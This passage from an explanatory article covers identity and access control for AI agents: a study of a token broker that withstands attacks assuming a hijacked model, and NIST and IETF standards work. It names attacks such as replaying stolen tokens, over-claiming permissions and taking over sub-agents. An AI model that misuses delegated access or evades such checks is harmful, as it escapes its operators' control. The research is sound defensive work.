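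The number of accounts is another obstacle. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which accounts and other identities belonging to software outnumbered those of people by 144 to one. Most of these probably aren't AI agents, but a company with a similar ratio can't review each one by hand. It would do better to let access expire unless the sponsor renews it.

### A test that assumes the model is hijacked

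Dantuluri and Sundi, who measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach, also tested whether one program could combine narrow permissions, withdrawal of access and logging. In their August 31, 2026 paper, they assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, so a safeguard counts only if it works regardless of what the model writes.

Their program, a broker of about 160 lines, stands between agents and tools. It gives each sub-agent a token for its subtask that works only with that sub-agent's identity. It checks the token at every call and records the chain of delegation. When the company revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it, so a sub-agent can't keep using access that its supervisor has lost.

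The researchers tried four kinds of attack: misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, getting an agent to take more permissions than its task needs, and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against a comparison system with one broad credential and no outside checks, but the broker blocked them. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, too short a delay to justify going without the checks.

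One of the 11 attacks used a token derived from a revoked one, but none tried to alter the log. The tests therefore support the broker's method of withdrawing access better than its method of tracing actions. Dantuluri and Sundi also built both systems themselves and used no live model in the tests. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

They then compared nine existing standards and token designs with eight requirements. For six requirements, at least one of the nine is fully sufficient. None fully provides the other two, which are prompt withdrawal of access and a complete record that nobody can secretly alter. These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and they aren't entirely consistent. In one table the researchers credit MCP with partial support for withdrawal and none for logging, and in another they do the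 reverse.

### Where the standards stand

NIST began its project on agent identity with its February 2026 concept paper, which drew more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples, while the NCCoE takes comments on a rolling basis. Separately, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from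 misuse.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is also at the drafting stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. By September, an IETF working group had adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes combining several extensions of OAuth to record a user's consent and to carry authority through more than one delegation. The charter of the IETF's OAuth group now mentions automated agents too.

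Otsuka and colleagues found in April that OAuth handles one delegation well but not a chain of them. The work on several delegations addresses this weakness. A company can already give each agent its own identity and use tokens that name both the agent and the requester. But to trace and withdraw authority across a long chain, especially one that involves other companies, it still has to rely on draft specifications or its own software.
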